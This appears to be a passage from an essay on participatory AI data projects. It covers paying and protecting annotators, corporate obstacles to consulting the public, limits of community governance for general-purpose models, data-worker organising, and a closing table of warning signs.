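### Partners or contractors

Some organisers worry that paying members turns partners into contractors, who deliver what the client ordered and then leave. But unpaid work can exploit people, and it excludes anyone who can't afford to do it. Gao and colleagues took both concerns seriously and paid a flat $40 to everyone who labelled, however little they did. They did not want to rely on goodwill, partly because human-rights activists already face pressure to sacrifice themselves. They also did not want to reward output alone, since some people spend longer on an article or find it more painful to read.

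The researchers did not pay participants for the introductory workshop, because it was meant as a first meeting and their universities would have found it difficult to process payments for the 113 people who had registered. Fifty came, so paying them at the later rate would have cost $3,000. The researchers also promised to pay for labelling without saying how much. They considered asking participants what would be fair, but thought budgets and administrative rules left participants little influence over the amount. Those limits may justify setting the amount without a vote, but not waiting to disclose it until people have agreed to the work.

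Some of the money arrived late, so researchers had to advance funds themselves. Participants' comments on pay were still mostly positive, although Gao and colleagues note that unhappy people may have kept quiet. In a survey, participants also asked for training, mentoring and public credit, and the paper thanks its contributors by name.

Tattle's rate was about ten times what the data industry pays in India. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found that most of the contributors they interviewed were satisfied and cared more about the cause than the money. One, an assistant professor with a secure salary, described the payment as "like a gift or a prize" but recognised that others might not see it that way. A past contributor, an author and technology policy consultant, declined to join a later project because the pay was too low. Attendance at that project was hard to predict, and Tattle had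 money left at the end. It divided this among the contributors, adding 932 rupees to the 1,800 they had received for each workshop.

Tattle's contributors were paid, but they still challenged the project. They pointed out that some slurs demean sex work as a profession and suggested a label for this. They also argued that a category called "sex-related crimes" should be about sexual violence. However, most left decisions about licences and dealings with platforms to Tattle because they felt these were outside their expertise, and only one pressed for more independence and control over how the dataset was governed. Some did not see online abuse as a priority. One journalist asked why Tattle was trying to solve it at all when journalists in the group had faced physical violence.

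Pay therefore seems to have had little to do with whether people acted as partners. A member becomes a contractor when she loses her say over the work, whether or not she is paid. The network can protect its members' say by paying them the same whether they approve the classifier or block it.

Relying on unpaid help excludes organisations with no time to spare, and these may be the ones that work with the poorest patients. Five Indian health organisations shaped Samiksha's topics and criteria without pay. All five were willing, and an hour of free advice is a reasonable request to make of a charity that wants better chatbots. Hamna and colleagues plan to pay organisations as their role grows.

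### The burden on participants

**Distressing material.** *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data worker who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job writing sexual messages for chatbots that users believed were AI. After months of this, he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

Tattle tried to prevent such harm by limiting exposure. Contributors could open the documents only during weekly workshops of no more than 90 minutes. They worked in groups and could get counselling from a mental health provider. The feminicide project relied more on mutual support. It ended its first workshop by honouring victims and doing a breathing exercise, and later offered a group chat and weekly calls. One participant found the calls "profoundly enriching".

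Neither study measured distress or reported how many people used the support, so there is no good evidence of how well it worked. Tattle's time limit is the safest of these measures because it reduces exposure whether or not anyone asks for help, but it is also the most likely to lapse when people start labelling alone. In the feminicide project, one person labelled 60 articles.

A small community has few people with the right experience, so the same people are asked to help with every project. The five health organisations had little capacity to write model answers or score chatbots, so Hamna and colleagues asked for a few hour-long conversations instead. All five were able to contribute this way, but the researchers then had to turn loose conversations into a scoring form, and they lost some of the organisations' advice in doing so.

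Gao and colleagues let people choose how much to do and invited experienced participants to lead small groups for the higher fee. This spread the work beyond the research team but gave more of it to people who probably already received the most requests. The network could also limit how often it asks any one member and train newer members to lead groups.

Gao and colleagues doubled their organising work and slowed the labelling when they replaced their three-language workshop with separate ones. The change improved the Spanish discussions but left Portuguese speakers without a follow-up workshop.

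As a shortcut, Samiksha's workers adapted 260 English questions from a chatbot's logs into each of three Indian languages. They found this easier than writing new questions, but many of the originals came from longer conversations and made little sense alone. The researchers left all 780 adapted questions out of the evaluation and now plan to have workers use English questions only as a starting point and add local details. A project with little money would do better to work properly in two languages than to translate hastily into five.

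Of the 45 participants in the two later feminicide workshops, 28 went on to label articles. Gao and colleagues regard leaving as a legitimate choice and argue that more participation is not always better. The group chat and weekly calls kept some people involved, and two annotators later offered to help organise a session on disagreements in the labels.

But the researchers don't report why the other 17 stopped. If the journalists most upset by threats leave first, later labels will come from people who find threats easier to bear and may judge them less serious. The network should ask everyone who leaves why, without requiring an answer, and compare their labels with those of people who stayed.

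### Why companies seldom do this

A company could easily afford a budget of $13,200, so money alone can't explain why commercial developers rarely run such projects. *Going public* (Groves, 2023), a study for the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with nine people at commercial AI companies and three outside experts on participation. The interviews took place in 2022, before OpenAI and Anthropic ran their experiments with public input, but they are still useful as accounts of the obstacles inside companies.

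One obstacle to participation was that it delayed product teams, which had deadlines to meet. "Their goal is to ship product," one practitioner said. Another was that nobody knew whose job it was. A user-research team might talk to users and a different team to policymakers. The people who wanted to consult the public often worked in ethics or policy teams, while other teams built the product and would have had to act on the results.

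Practitioners also feared engaging communities badly. One described companies that release a product, discover that it hurts a community and then rush to that community for help. Some wondered whether no engagement would be better than engagement that exploited people. This worry about participation-washing is reasonable, but it can also become an excuse to consult nobody, even though the company would still make decisions that affect people and would hear fewer objections.

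Companies had little reason to publish what they learned. One company brought in outside experts under confidentiality agreements and owned whatever they worked on together. Public criticism of a failed attempt could also hurt the people who had organised it. As a result, other companies had few examples to copy.

Some practitioners argued that participation would improve products and the company's reputation. But one said they spent less time on public engagement than they otherwise would have because they already knew their language model needed serious work on truthfulness. That objection is fair when a fault is obvious, but much weaker when the company doesn't know what counts as a fault, as with the message about the journalist's daughter.

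Buyers can create the same pressure as shareholders. Tattle learned that its bid to write 2,000 Hindi safety prompts for MLCommons, an industry consortium, looked expensive, and MLCommons accepted it only as a pilot. If all 23 contributors had attended all six workshops, their basic pay would have come to about 124 rupees per prompt, compared with the 10 rupees Samiksha paid for a question. A woman who runs a data-work firm told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that new companies quote very low rates to win contracts. A supplier that pays well can therefore lose contracts to one that doesn't, even if both want to treat people fairly.

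Groves suggests that governments could require some public participation in the AI systems they buy. Companies could also let the public join existing practices such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A purchasing rule seems more promising because it would give the product team a reason to care. The rule would need to specify what participants can decide, or suppliers could satisfy it with one survey.

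### General-purpose models

The journalists' network can name the people its platform's classifier affects, but the maker of a general-purpose model can't, because people may use the same model to write homework, answer medical questions and draft court documents. One of Groves's interviewees contrasted such models with medical devices, which have "this very specific intended use". Without a defined use, organisers don't know whom to invite, and participants don't know what they are judging. Groves concludes that participatory methods may not suit these models at all.

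One reply is that communities can govern particular uses of a model. Samiksha, for example, tested general-purpose models, but only on health questions. A hospital, newsroom or platform can let a community make decisions about its product, whichever model the product uses.

Letting a community govern one use of a model works well for most everyday decisions, but the community has no control over how the developer trained the underlying model, and the developer can replace that model with another. Some harms also occur outside any use that a community governs. For example, journalists might help a platform improve its classifier for threats, while a stalker uses an unrelated chatbot to write threats that the classifier can't catch. Only that chatbot's developer or a government can set a rule against helping him. Rules for the whole model therefore still need input from the general public,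 and communities need a way to report problems that they can't fix in their own product.

### What data workers ask for

Data workers have been organising for several years. Mathenge recounts in *Data Workers Organizing* that moderators in Nairobi formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Koebler reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association, where Asia is now secretary general, is fighting for better pay, benefits and mental health services. It also wants an end to strict confidentiality agreements. Many of these workers earn a few dollars a day.

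At the end of November 2026, more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, a global network for data workers. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* ("Data workers behind AI join forces"), reports that data workers at the launch asked for more visibility and recognition. They also discussed the difficulty of organising when contracts forbid people to talk about their work. The network plans to offer training and support for labour disputes, and hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027. Milagros Miceli, who leads research at one of the organisations behind the network, describes it as a place where data workers can fight together for pay, protection and respect.

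Workers in rich countries have similar complaints. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists low wages, unpaid training, unclear performance measures and no mental health protection. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) calls data work essential but "largely precarious and invisible".

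On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted a convention on decent work in the platform economy. It may help people who get their work through online platforms, but governments still have to put it into national law. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) welcomes the convention's provisions on automated systems but finds some of the language on automated decisions vague.

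### Are annotators an affected community?

These demands are mostly about working conditions, but annotators also have a stake in the systems they help to build. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that workers described training AI to automate jobs as a risk. Some workers also appear in the data. Dachwitz mentions Susana Opazo, a Chilean data worker who films her own housework to train robots. Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces, treats them as experts on the industry.

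Annotators know things about a dataset that its designers may miss. In *Safe from the Start*, Rothschild (2025) argues that annotators should audit datasets as well as label them, because they look at individual items more closely than developers usually do. Crowdworkers for ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, chose from a list of labels that included offensive and pornographic terms. Rothschild asks whether they could have warned the designers before the collection became a standard test. Nobody knows whether they noticed the problem, but a worker who did would have needed someone to report it to and assurance that she wouldn't lose her job.

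Paid annotators are therefore an affected community, but they are not a substitute for the others. A moderator in Nairobi who labels threats for eight hours has a strong claim to shorter shifts, counselling and a way to challenge the guide, but she may not know what a veiled threat means to a reporter in Mexico City. If the platform counted her as its "affected community", it could leave out the journalists and still claim to have consulted those affected. The mandate should give annotators rights over their working conditions and a protected way to report faults in the data, and give journalists their own rights over the definition of a threat.

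### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes the release date before the first workshop | It wants approval, or has left participation too late | Move the date, or tell members plainly that they can only advise |
| Nobody on the product team attends | An ethics or policy team is running the project alone | Name a product manager who must answer every proposal |
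| Members start work without knowing their pay | The organisers have not settled the budget | Publish the rate and payment date before recruiting |
| The same three people speak for the community at every meeting | Others lack time, money or an interpreter | Pay for time, rotate roles and limit requests to each person |
| One language group always gets its guide last | The team treats translation as a final step | Budget for that group to hold its own workshop and write its own examples |
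| Members leave after the most disturbing batches | Sessions are too long, or people are working alone | Shorten sessions, label in groups and ask leavers what went wrong |
| Annotators never report a fault in the guide | They fear losing work or breaking a confidentiality clause | Protect such reports in the contract and pay for the time they take |
| A company calls a general-purpose model "community-approved" | A community approved one use of it | Name the community, the use and the version it tested |
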